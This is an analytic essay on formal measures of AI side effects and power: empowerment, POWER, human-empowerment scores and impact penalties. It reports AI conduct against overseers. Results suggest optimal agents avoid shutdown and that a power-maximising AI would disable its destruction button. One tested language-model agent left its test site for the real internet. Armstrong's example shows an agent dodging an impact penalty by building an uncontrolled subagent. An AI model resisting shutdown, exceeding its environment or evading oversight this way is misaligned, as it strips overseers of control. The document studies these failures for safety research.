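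A designer can also penalize harm to particular people directly. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents can grant favours that might damage the work of a team that isn't there to object. An explicit penalty for such damage reduced the share of these risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also made the agents less helpful. They granted 70.5% of the favours instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of those who asked for help also fell by seven points.

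## How much influence is available to an agent, whether or not it uses it?

Attainable utility requires somebody to supply a list of goals. Empowerment needs no goals, because it measures how many different futures an agent can reliably bring about. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one, even when they have no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared. The researchers who introduced empowerment in 2005 suggested that animals without a specific goal behave as if they were trying to keep their empowerment high.

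### Counting futures

Suppose an agent in state s picks a sequence of n actions in advance and carries it out without reacting to anything along the way. If A is the sequence and S′ is the state that follows it, the agent's n-step empowerment is

𝔈ₙ(s) = max I(A; S′),

where the maximum is over every probability distribution that the agent could use to choose A. This is the channel capacity from the agent's actions to the later state. If a friend of the agent could see only the final state of the room, empowerment would be the largest number of bits per attempt that the agent could reliably send the friend by rearranging things.

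In a deterministic world, the agent's actions determine the final state, so I(A; S′) equals the entropy of S′. This entropy is greatest when every reachable final state is equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ N, where N is the number of final states the agent can reach and tell apart.

| Starting state | Final states after one step | One-step empowerment, in bits | Final states after two steps | Two-step empowerment, in bits |
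|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (on the table) | T, S, B | 1.58 | T, S, B | 1.58 |
| S (on the shelf) | T, S | 1 | T, S, B | 1.58 |
| B (broken) | B | 0 | B | 0 |

With a horizon of one step, the agent has less influence when the vase is on the shelf. With a horizon of two steps, the difference disappears because the agent has time to bring the vase down and smash it. A very long horizon can hide differences that matter. In a maze of 100 connected squares, an agent in a dead end can reach fewer squares in five moves than an agent at a junction. With 100 moves, either agent can reach every square, so both score log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

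Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows. Someone at the bottom of the stairs who can't see the staircase lamp or its upper switch has no empowerment over the lamp. If they learn the position of the upper switch, they have 1 bit. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that distinguishing more states of the world never lowers an agent's average empowerment.

### Why take the maximum?

Causal strength gave a score of 0 to an agent that always smashes the vase. Empowerment avoids this by taking the maximum over action distributions, so it measures potential influence rather than factual influence. The distribution that achieves the maximum doesn't describe how the agent will behave. For example, in T it assigns each action a probability of 1/3, but few agents would choose to smash the vase that often.

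A designer could also ignore the agent's habits by giving every action the same probability, which would be easier to calculate. But Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, show that this can understate the influence available to the agent. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to the same state and one leads to a different state. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. The maximum is 1 bit, which the agent would achieve by taking the unusual action half the time and any of the other 99 the rest of the time.

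Long horizons make the problem worse, because many action sequences end in the same state. In another example from Jung and colleagues, an agent has two distinct options, but a larger share of longer sequences leads to a state it can never leave. If all sequences are equally likely, the effective number of outcomes falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps, but it stays at 2 if the probabilities are chosen to maximize it.

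The objection that empowerment depends on how the designer encodes the agent's actions is wrong about duplicate actions. If the designer lists five ways to smash the vase instead of one, empowerment in T is still 1.58 bits, whereas a uniform choice among the actions gave 1.15. Renaming the actions doesn't change empowerment either, nor does adding an action that picks at random between two existing ones.

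Empowerment does depend on how finely the designer divides actions into steps. Suppose the designer splits "smash" into two commands, "raise hand" and "strike", and the description of the room leaves out the agent's hand. The agent can no longer break the vase in one step, so one-step empowerment in T falls from 1.58 bits to 1, although the agent and the room are the same. Fixing the horizon in seconds instead of commands would largely solve this. Empowerment also changes if the designer leaves an action off the list, but in that case it correctly describes a less capable agent.

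### Computing it

When chance plays a part, counting final states is not enough. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves a guess about the best distribution until the answer settles:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each final state is overall.
3. For each sequence, calculate the relative entropy between the final states it leads to and this overall distribution. The result, d, is high if the sequence has unusual effects.
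4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2ᵈ, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average of d, which is the mutual information, stops changing.

In the example with 100 actions, the algorithm gives the unusual action a probability of 1/2 after one round. On the thick carpet, where a blow breaks the vase only 60% of the time, it takes longer to converge, but it is close to its final result after one round.

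| Round | Do nothing | Shelve | Strike | Mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.182 |
| After one round | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 1.216 |
| Final answer | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 1.218 |

The carpet lowers one-step empowerment from 1.58 bits to 1.22, as if the agent could choose among 2.3 outcomes instead of three. Striking gets the lowest probability because its result sometimes looks the same as the result of doing nothing.

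The method requires much more computation as the horizon grows. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million sequences of ten. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that a program must also solve a separate problem of this kind for every state. In the version that Jung and colleagues use, the computation in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences.

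Jung and colleagues developed a version of empowerment for continuous worlds, in which positions and speeds can take any value. If such a world is deterministic, almost every sequence of actions ends in a slightly different state, so empowerment is always at its maximum and can't be used to distinguish situations. They therefore add a little random noise, so that outcomes too close to distinguish count as nearly the same.

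If the description of a room included every air molecule, an agent that could still wave its arms would have as many possible final states after a vase broke as before, and empowerment would saturate. Adding noise or coarse-graining the states prevents this, but the score then depends on how much noise the designer adds or which states they group together. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes comparing machines by their empowerment per joule of energy. Takahashi and Hayashi accept that the numbers are comparable only if everyone uses the same coarse-graining, noise and horizon.

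Faster methods are less general. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, replace the repeated sampling with a formula that assumes bell-shaped uncertainty and statistically independent components. They tested it only on a simulated pendulum whose dynamics they already knew. As expected, empowerment was highest when the pendulum stood upright and still, where a small push can send it either way.

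### From a situation to an act

Empowerment depends on the agent's situation and not on which act it chooses, so an agent in T has 1.58 bits whether it is about to smash the vase or leave the room. The calculation compares the agent's possible actions with one another, not with the agent's absence. To measure the influence of an act, a designer has to add a baseline, for instance by subtracting the agent's empowerment after a no-op from its empowerment after the act. With a two-step horizon, shelving the vase scores 0 and smashing it scores −1.58.

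This comparison handles large amounts of damage better than relative reachability does. A room with 100 vases has 3¹⁰⁰ possible states, so an agent with a long enough horizon has about 158 bits of empowerment. Each broken vase divides the number of reachable states by three, which lowers empowerment by 1.58 bits. The hundredth therefore counts as much as the first, whereas the sixth barely counted under relative reachability.

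But empowerment doesn't distinguish valuable options from trivial ones. If the room holds one vase and a dial with 1,000 positions that the agent can jam, smashing the vase still reduces empowerment by 1.58 bits, while jamming the dial reduces it by about 11. The dial also ranked above the vase under relative reachability, but by a much smaller margin.

Krakovna and colleagues make the more basic objection that one option can replace another without changing the total. In their example, an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. The agent's empowerment may stay the same, so a penalty for losing empowerment would not discourage it from destroying the vase.

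Suppose someone in the table world offers the agent a lamp, just once, if it throws the vase out of the window. The agent can reach three states with the vase if it refuses, or three with the lamp if it accepts, since it could leave the lamp on the table, put it on the shelf or smash it. Empowerment is 1.58 bits either way, so the loss of the vase scores 0. Relative reachability without discounting gives the exchange a score of 0.5, because three of the six states are now out of reach and gaining the lamp states doesn't cancel that loss.

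The objection seems to rule out using a change in total empowerment to detect side effects. A designer could compare the reachable states one by one instead of their totals, but that would amount to relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues point out that rewarding the agent for high empowerment would discourage irreversible side effects but encourage interference, since other people's actions can also reduce the agent's options.

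### Less influence for the AI, or more for people?

Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing an AI for its empowerment so that it would avoid positions where it could easily do damage. But in the table world, smashing the vase lowers the agent's empowerment from 1.58 bits to 0. A penalty on the level of empowerment would therefore reward the agent for breaking the vase, a problem that Amodei and colleagues recognised. If the designer penalizes only increases compared with a no-op, the penalty neither rewards nor discourages smashing the vase.

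The opposite policy, maximising an AI's own empowerment, is worse. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death and describe maximising empowerment as a natural drive to avoid it. Such a drive may be useful in a model of an animal, but it would give an AI a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

In a third approach, the AI raises the empowerment of the person it serves. Suppose, as before, that the owner of the vase can't reach the shelf. Shelving the vase then lowers the owner's empowerment from 1 bit to 0, while the robot's own two-step empowerment stays the same. So only a measure based on the owner gives the robot a reason to leave the vase within reach. A robot can also empower someone by giving them information, such as the position of the upper switch on the stairs.

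Having more options is not always good for a person. A parent who moves a vase out of a toddler's reach lowers the toddler's empowerment and is right to do so. An assistant that maximised a person's empowerment would act as if extra options always helped people attain their goals. It would also have to decide whose empowerment to raise when several people shared a room.

### Helping another agent

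*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* compares agents that raise their own empowerment with agents that raise another's. In one simulation, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums, and each agent can turn only its own hinge. Each agent's empowerment is its influence over its own angle 1.3 seconds later. The researchers varied the strength of each agent and recorded whether its pendulum came within one radian of vertical.

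When both agents pursued their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to stand upright and use the tendon to hold the weaker one down. Agents of similar strength could both stand upright, but each usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent. Neither agent stood upright if both had a maximum torque below about 0.5.

The researchers then made the right-hand agent maximise the empowerment of the left-hand one. The left-hand agent now stood upright across a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not stand under the selfish policy. It could stand with less strength of its own when its helper was stronger. This is the clearest evidence here that one agent can help another without knowing what the other wants. But an upright pendulum is an easy case, because the position that gives the agent the most influence is also the one most designers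 would choose as its goal.

A more troubling result came from a simulated flock in which each agent moved at a constant speed, tended to align with its neighbours and could adjust how fast it turned. When no agent pursued empowerment, they all ended up heading the same way, and each had little influence over its own direction. When 125 agents each pursued their own empowerment, they formed two streams moving in opposite directions and kept much more individual control.

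In another run, 99 agents in a flock of 100 maximised the empowerment of one leader. The leader gained empowerment and moved against the rest of the flock. The other agents lined up with one another, giving up their own freedom of direction to give the leader more. An assistant that served one person this way could make everyone else less free, unless the designer also counted other people's empowerment.

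No people took part in these simulations. The method also approximates each agent's actions as small pushes with roughly proportional effects. When an agent chooses its next action, it assumes that the others will do nothing. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, note that other researchers have used related measures of information to train AI systems that assist human users.

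### Agents that act through text

Song and colleagues wanted to assess the abilities of language-model agents without writing a test for every goal. These agents read a description of their situation and respond with text, such as a web address or a command to a software tool. Nobody can list all the possible texts, so the researchers estimated information from records of what the agents did.

The EELMA program turns each text into a short list of numbers and trains a neural network to pick out the true later observation from decoys taken from other records. The network does this once given only the present observation and once given the agent's action as well. The estimate is based on how much adding the action helps. Each half of the training maximises a lower bound on mutual information, which is why researchers call such methods variational. But the difference between two lower bounds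 is not itself a bound, so the estimate can be too high or too low. It can even be negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

A larger limitation is that the program estimates the information agents send through their actions under their own policies, not the maximum they could send. Song and colleagues call this quantity "effective empowerment". It measures factual influence, which can be far below the channel capacity, the influence available to the agent. In two puzzle games, the gap widened as the puzzles became harder and the agents found fewer of the available options.

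EELMA's estimates were fairly accurate in games where the researchers could calculate effective empowerment directly. They ranked situations in much the same order as the direct calculation, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. EELMA also worked with different descriptions of the same position, such as "at x=2, y=1" and a rephrased version. When the researchers varied the wording in a grid game, its typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for a method that counted each text as a separate state. The network had in effect learned a coarse-graining from the data, grouping different descriptions of the same position.

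Agents usually performed better when their effective empowerment was higher. When the researchers stopped asking agents to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. They also tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on copies of real websites. Effective empowerment and task reward were strongly correlated on three of the four sites. The models are now old, so the results are better evidence about the measure than about current agents.

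The exceptions show what the measure misses. On the shopping site, there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks required reasoning about prices more than finding the right page. On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, one model left the test site in 40% of its attempts and browsed the real internet, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it failed its tasks. In simulated customer service for a retailer, where every model failed more than nine times in ten, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented many invalid commands and the program counted the different error messages as influence.

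In the test most relevant to safety, Song and colleagues changed the shopping administration site so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them before it could start work. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Entering valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. Most of the difference came from the password, because a correct username alone gives no access.

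Song and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use such jumps to detect when an agent gains access to something important, even if nobody listed that kind of access in advance. This is promising, but the jump depends partly on the agent's failures. Like the specific total effect, the score compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour, so its true value would be 0 for an agent that typed the correct password every time. A monitor based on channel capacity would avoid this problem by comparing the correct password with everything else the agent could have typed. But this would require knowing what those other texts would have done, and records of a reliable agent contain few examples of them.

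## Does having many options mean being able to attain goals?

Empowerment does not depend on what anyone wants. Someone locked in a room with a thousand light switches has high empowerment, even though they probably can't get most of the things they want. Several researchers have therefore proposed measures of power that start from a range of goals and score how well an agent or a person could attain them.

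### Average value over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the POWER of a state as the average value an agent could obtain from it if it pursued each of many reward functions optimally:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)].

The average is over reward functions R drawn from a distribution the analyst chooses. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an average per step.

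If each state in the table world has a random reward between 0 and 1, POWER is 0.75 in T and 0.5 in B, the same averages that random goals gave before. In S, it is about 0.74 when γ is 0.9, because the agent needs two steps to smash the vase.

A score of 0.5 is odd for B because an agent there can change nothing. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that POWER partly measures luck, meaning how valuable the available outcomes already are. Oberman also objects that POWER depends on a distribution of reward functions, a dependence Turner and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the analyst is certain that the agent wants a broken vase, B has the highest possible POWER.

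POWER is an average over goals, so a gain for one goal can also cancel a loss for another, whereas the attainable utility penalty adds up the size of the change for each goal. As with random goals, smashing the vase barely lowers the average in a room with many other options.

### What most goals have in common

Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether agents with very different goals would tend to seek power. They needed a definition of "most goals" that didn't depend on choosing one distribution over goals. They therefore take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, which gives a family of reward functions. A statement holds for "most" reward functions if, in every such family, at least as many members support it as oppose it.

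For example, suppose the rewards in the table world are 3, 2 and 1, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards to T, S and B. In four of them, a state with a whole vase has the highest reward, so the agent does best by not breaking the vase.

The general theorem compares sets of long-run outcomes. If one set contains a copy of another, identical except for which states are involved, then for most reward functions, ending up in the larger set is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in the smaller one. The proof requires that the two sets and any remaining outcomes don't share states in ways that would invalidate the comparison. The theorem applies to shutdown, which designers often model as a single state that the agent can never leave. If an agent can reach 1,000 other states and stay in any of them, randomly shuffling the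 rewards among all 1,001 states gives shutdown the highest reward only once in 1,001 times. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward would tend to avoid shutdown.

These results assume a finite world that the agent fully observes, an optimal policy and a suitable symmetry in the environment. They also count every shuffle of a reward function equally, although designers don't choose rewards at random. POWER is an average, so a few goals that gain a lot can outweigh many that lose a little. Turner gives an example in which moving to a state with more POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

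Turner also relaxes the assumption that agents are optimal. Suppose box A holds one card, box B holds two, and an agent may take one card. If changing the agent's settings can redirect it from any card to any other, more settings will lead it to box B than to box A. Turner argues that useful training methods are often "retargetable" in this sense, so the tendency to keep options open should extend to agents that are far from optimal. This claim concerns the range of possible settings and does not establish what any particular trained system will do.

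### How likely this person is to succeed

A person may have an option without being able to use it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore base their measure on how people would actually behave. A goal g is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The person's capability of attaining g from state s is

C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g, and γ E[C(s′, g)] otherwise,

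or 0 if the process ends without reaching g. The expected value depends on the AI's policy, on what other people do and on what this person would do if they wanted g. Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on a list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goals and ζ is greater than 1. Someone who can reliably attain any one of k goals, and no others on the list, has log₂ k bits.

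Heitzig and Potham call capability a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. Like reachability, it is a discounted probability of arriving somewhere, and the two are equal if the goal is a single state and the person acts optimally. Like attainable utility, it is the value of a state for each goal in a list, with a reward of 1 for attaining the goal. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), calls the same idea a compromise between the two. Scoring every goal between 0 and 1 avoids having to choose a common scale for utilities.

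Most of the formula follows from conditions that Heitzig and Potham think any measure of this kind should meet.

| Condition | What it forces |
|---|---|
| Capability depends continuously on the capabilities in the possible next states, and a possibility common to two situations does not affect which is better | An expected value, perhaps on a transformed scale |
| Goals' names don't matter, more capability for any goal means more power, goals with unchanged capability don't affect comparisons, and unreachable goals add nothing | A sum over goals |
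| Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | Terms that rise faster and faster as capability increases |
| Delaying every goal equally does not change which of two situations gives more power | Terms of the form C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Powers in two independent situations add up | A logarithm |

The conditions don't determine ζ or require the simple discount γ, which Heitzig and Potham describe as a pragmatic choice. For example, someone may want a lamp either on or off. If they control the lamp, they have 1 bit of power. If the lamp is stuck, they have 0 bits, because one goal is certain and the other is impossible. If chance decides, each goal has a capability of 0.5 and power is 1 − ζ bits. Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2, which makes this −1 bit, the negative of the value for full control.

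Under this choice, a robot that jams a randomly flickering lamp raises the person's power from −1 bit to 0 without giving them any control over the lamp. The score therefore partly measures how predictable a person's surroundings are. Predictability is different from influence, though there is a case for counting it, since people can plan around a lamp that is always off.

The difference from empowerment is clearest when people make mistakes. Suppose a robot offers someone a menu on which each item leads to a different outcome, and they are 20 times as likely to choose the item they want as any other single item. They choose correctly 83% of the time with five items, but only 17% of the time with 100. When ζ is 2, their power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 items and falls to 1.5 bits with 100. Empowerment keeps rising, reaching 6.6 bits with 100 items, because it doesn't account for mistakes.

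### From attained goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two kinds of measure. They imagine an observer who has a list of N goals, considers each equally likely to be the one a person is pursuing, and watches what happens over a fixed number of steps. Goal revelation is the average number of bits that the observer learns about the person's goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

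floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actual behaviour ≤ empowerment.

The floor assumes that no course of events satisfies two goals at once. The observer can then guess that the person wanted whatever they got. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, so events must carry a good deal of information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, makes this precise. If the observer's guesses are wrong at most a fraction e of the time, goal revelation is at least

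log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. Individual power supplies the limit on errors, e = 1 − 2^I/N. The floor is 0 if this limit is no better than the error rate of random guessing.

Goal revelation can't exceed the information that flows from a person's actual actions to later states, because a goal affects the world only through those actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure this flow with directed information, which excludes people's reactions to events they didn't cause. Empowerment is the maximum of this flow over all the ways the person could act, so it is at least as large as the other two measures.

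If the owner of a vase in T can reliably leave it, shelve it or smash it, and each result is a goal, all four quantities are 1.58 bits. In more complicated situations, any quantity after the first can be large while the one before it in the chain is zero.

### Switches that work and doors that don't

In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person stands in a hall with four rooms and wants to enter one of them within three steps. The hall also has a board of seven switches, and a robot decides whether the switches or the doors respond to the person.

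If only the switches work, at each step the person can flip one of seven or do nothing. Eight distinguishable choices at each of three steps give 8³ = 512 courses of events, and log₂ 512 is 9 bits. If only the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or wait throughout. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 courses of events, or about 3.70 bits.

| | Switches work | Doors work |
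|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of entering the desired room | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would keep every door locked. Its preference for this would grow without limit as switches or steps were added. The person could raise goal revelation to as much as 2 bits by using the switches to signal which room they wanted, but they would still be in the hall.

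High goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a machine has one button for putting a vase on the table and another for putting it on the shelf. Each works 90% of the time, and otherwise the machine stops the same way whichever button the person pressed. An observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and learns the goal 90% of the time, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. The floor for e = 0.1 is 1 − h(0.1), or 0.53 bits.

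Now someone secretly swaps the wires. A person who wants the vase on the table presses the same button as before, but 90% of the time the vase goes to the shelf. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal, so goal revelation remains 0.9 bits. But the person never gets what they want, so the floor falls to 0. An assistant trained to maximise goal revelation would have no reason to prefer the correct wiring.

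This result holds only if the person keeps pressing the wrong button. Most people would notice the problem after a few attempts, and their capability would return to 0.9. Scrambling is more worrying when feedback is slow or confusing, as it might be with a pension plan.

### How often the measures agree

Both examples are contrived, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments of 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, linked by random probabilities. Each outcome was a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to produce the one they wanted.

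On average, states had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. Most of the remaining uncertainty about goals came from randomness in the outcomes. A smaller part arose because two goals called for the same action in about a third of states.

Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. The floor always ranks states in the same order as individual power here, so goal revelation and power also agreed in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare these rates to a coin flip, but two unrelated scores would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time. Near misses were also common, with the highest-floor state ranking, on average, above 96% of states for goal revelation.

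That level of agreement is probably optimistic. Every outcome in these environments was something the person might want, and no interface was scrambled, so the simulation excluded both of the failures described above. The rankings also agreed less when there were more actions and outcomes.

### Estimating a floor from logs

Capabilities are hard to observe because they include what would have happened if people had wanted something else. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor on goal revelation that an analyst can estimate from records of how people used a system. Let p be the share of sessions in which users attained the goal they were pursuing. Let q be the average share of all the listed goals that a session satisfied, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. Goal revelation is then at least

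p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the relative entropy between success when the agent pursues a goal and success by chance, and it allows goals to overlap. If there are ten goals and an average session satisfies 1.5 of them, q is 0.15.

| Users who attain their goal | Floor, in bits |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.51 |
| 40% | 0.26 |
| 15% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.23 |

A system that frustrates every user gets nearly the same score as one that serves 40% of them, because what people wanted can also be inferred from consistent failure. The floor is therefore good news only if p is larger than q. The success rate itself seems more useful for monitoring how much power people keep, with q as a correction for goals that are easy to satisfy by accident.

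For each session, the calculation needs a record of which goal the user was pursuing and which of the listed goals the session satisfied. A program can often check which goals were satisfied from the log, for example by testing whether a payment went through. Identifying the user's goal may require asking the user or guessing, and an AI that supplied the guesses could make itself look helpful. The proof also assumes that all the goals are equally common, which is rarely true of real logs. If users give up on goals that the system blocks, those goals disappear from the records and the success rate may rise.

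### With the AI and without it

A power score describes a person's situation. An analyst can use it to measure an AI's influence on that person by calculating the score with and without the AI and taking the difference. This is straightforward with Heitzig and Potham's formula because it already includes the AI's policy.

Suppose, as before, that the owner of the vase can't reach the shelf. The three goals are for the vase to end up on the table, on the shelf or broken, and the baseline is a room with no robot.

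| Robot | Goals the owner can attain | Power, in bits | Influence on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Table, broken | 1 | – |
| Shelves the vase on request | Table, shelf, broken | 1.58 | +0.58 |
| Shelves the vase and leaves it there | Shelf | 0 | −1 |
| Shelves on request but prevents smashing | Table, shelf | 1 | 0 |

The last robot gives the owner one option and takes away another, so its score is 0, which hides both changes. Comparing empowerment had the same weakness. Oberman begins with a stricter comparison, in which one situation gives a person at least as much power as another only if it is at least as good for every possible utility function. By that standard, having this robot and being without it can't be ranked by how much power they give the owner. This is more informative than a score of 0, but the standard leaves many pairs of situations unranked.

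To get a single number, Oberman measures value with the person's original utility function. The disempowerment index is the value the person could originally have attained alone, minus the expected value of the actual outcome with the AI. It is positive if the person is worse off.

Using the original person as the baseline matters because people change. In Oberman's example, someone starts asking an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and after a year can't find the way alone. Suppose the driver could once reach eight destinations unaided, which is 3 bits of power. With the assistant the driver still has 3 bits, but alone they can now reach only two destinations, which is 1 bit. The assistant has made no difference relative to the original driver, but it adds 2 bits relative to today's driver without it, so under the second comparison it gets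 credit for a dependence it created. Oberman avoids this by keeping the original baseline, but acknowledges that it is also a limitation to compare someone forever with an earlier self whose unaided skills have since faded.

Neither comparison measures how vulnerable the driver has become to the assistant. To measure this, Oberman defines a person's power as the value they can guarantee even if the adviser sends the worst possible messages. Suppose another driver knows the way but follows the assistant's directions 60% of the time. With a helpful assistant, this driver always reaches the destination. With the worst possible one, the driver has a 40% chance of arriving. The gap of 60 percentage points is influence that the helpful assistant has but doesn't use. Oberman proves that if the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone, relying on the adviser more never raises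 the guaranteed value, whatever the person wants.

Oberman measures the adviser's own power separately, as the largest total variation distance the adviser could create between the course of events and the course the person would follow by default without it. In a single step, this distance can't exceed the share of behaviour that follows the advice, which is 0.6 for this driver. Like other measures based on total variation, it has the defect of treating a harmless detour and a fatal one alike.

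Counting help as part of a person's power also affects what an AI would do if it tried to maximise that power. In a simple model from Heitzig and Potham, such an AI would usually let people pause it but would disable the button that destroys it, because destruction would permanently remove its help. They suggest making the AI assume that it might break down at any step, so that it avoids leaving people dependent on it.

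When an AI affects several people, someone has to decide how to combine their scores. Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and a higher ξ gives more protection to those with little power. If two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, P is 0. Taking one person's only bit makes P negative, however much power the other gains. This would prevent an AI from acting like the simulated flock that gave up its freedom for one leader. It is a moral choice about inequality, which Heitzig and Potham defend as a way to protect minimal individual rights.

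### Which goals, and whose behaviour?

Measures of this kind depend heavily on the list of goals. The board of switches is useless only because none of the four goals involves it. Suppose someone adds seven goals of the form "this switch is up". The person can then attain seven of the eleven goals with the switches working (2.81 bits of power) and four with the doors working (2 bits). Locking the doors now scores higher on this measure too, although nothing about the hall has changed.

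Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list of goals can distort the score by splitting some goals into many variants or including very broad ones, and that someone could manipulate it. One remedy they consider is to make every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. The score would then depend on how states are described. Including the position of a dial with 1,000 settings, for example, would multiply the number of goals by 1,000. The 2025 version had rejected single states as goals because they seemed too specific for complex worlds and because the score would behave badly as the world model became more detailed. Weighting goals by how likely people are to hold them would reduce the problem but bring back the prior that Oberman wants to avoid.

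The robot's model of human behaviour matters just as much. If the robot wrongly believes that the owner of a vase could never lift it onto the shelf, it assigns that goal a capability of 0, so blocking the shelf appears to leave the owner no worse off. If it overestimates people's abilities, it may offer them the menu with 100 items. Data can correct some of these errors, but the formula also requires predicting what people would do to pursue goals they have never had.

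A model that gives an AI good incentives may be a poor way to measure people's power. In the 2025 version, the AI assumes that people choose their actions as if it will do the worst thing it hasn't promised not to do. Heitzig and Potham explain that this assumption is meant to give the AI a reason to make promises, since each promise lets people plan with more confidence, and is not meant to be realistic. An auditor who used the same assumption to estimate people's power would get the wrong answer wherever people already trust the AI.

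## Can an agent change a great deal and still score low?

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) measure what the agent itself could do, so they can miss large changes it causes in other ways, such as by building a machine that acts for it. They can also miss the combined effect of many steps that are each too small to matter, or of many agents that do damage only together. These gaps are in the definitions, so toy worlds are enough to find them.

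### Building a second robot

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a robot in a grid with two buttons. The task reward is 1 the first time any robot steps onto the blue button. The only auxiliary reward is 1 the first time any robot steps onto the red button, and the penalty depends on how much of this reward the robot could attain. The robot starts eight moves from the red button, so its attainable utility is γ⁸, or 0.43 when γ is 0.9. The robot is next to the parts for a subagent, a second robot that will act on its own.

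The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with a no-op, so an agent that takes only no-ops never incurs a penalty. The agent therefore only has to avoid a penalty while it builds a subagent to act for it. During assembly it stays where it is, and walking to the red button remains the best way to get the button pressed, so its attainable utility doesn't change. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then pursue the agent's goal. Because of this pause, switching the subagent on doesn't change the agent's attainable utility either. The agent can then stand still forever without penalty while the subagent pursues that goal.

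Armstrong shows in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that this defeats every deviation measure, including coarse-graining, which doesn't refer to the agent's abilities. If the agent's last action was a no-op, the actual and baseline states are identical, whatever the subagent has done. In a world with chance events, the penalty may not be exactly zero, but the remainder comes from those events.

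### Gains and losses under the inaction baseline

The inaction baseline is harder to evade because the agent never builds the subagent in that scenario. Even with this baseline, whether the penalty works depends on what it measures.

If the penalty counts only gains in ability, an agent that is d moves from the red button incurs max(0, γᵈ − γ⁸) at each step. The short route to the blue button takes nine moves and passes beside the red one, where the penalty for that single step is 0.9 − 0.43 = 0.47. If the penalty has a large weight, the agent will instead take a winding 28-move route that avoids the area around the red button.

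A subagent can take the short route without any penalty because the formula refers only to the agent. When the subagent is beside the red button, it could press the button in one move, but the agent is still eight moves away. If building the subagent takes five turns, the subagent reaches the blue button after 14 turns instead of 28, and the discounted reward rises from 0.05 to 0.23. Building the subagent is worthwhile whenever it takes fewer than 19 turns.

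This works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent. If the subagent would obey when the agent shouted "go south!", the agent could get the red button pressed in one turn, and its attainable utility would jump to 0.9. The penalty therefore gives the agent a perverse incentive to build something it can't command.

The subagent can go near the red button but can't press it. If it were about to step onto the button, the agent could earn the auxiliary reward just by waiting, so the agent's attainable utility would rise. The restriction has weakened from "do not be able to do this" to "do not do this", and AUP has in effect become a coarse-grained measure with a short list of variables. A handful of auxiliary rewards gives much less protection than the billions of variables that Armstrong and Levinstein wanted.

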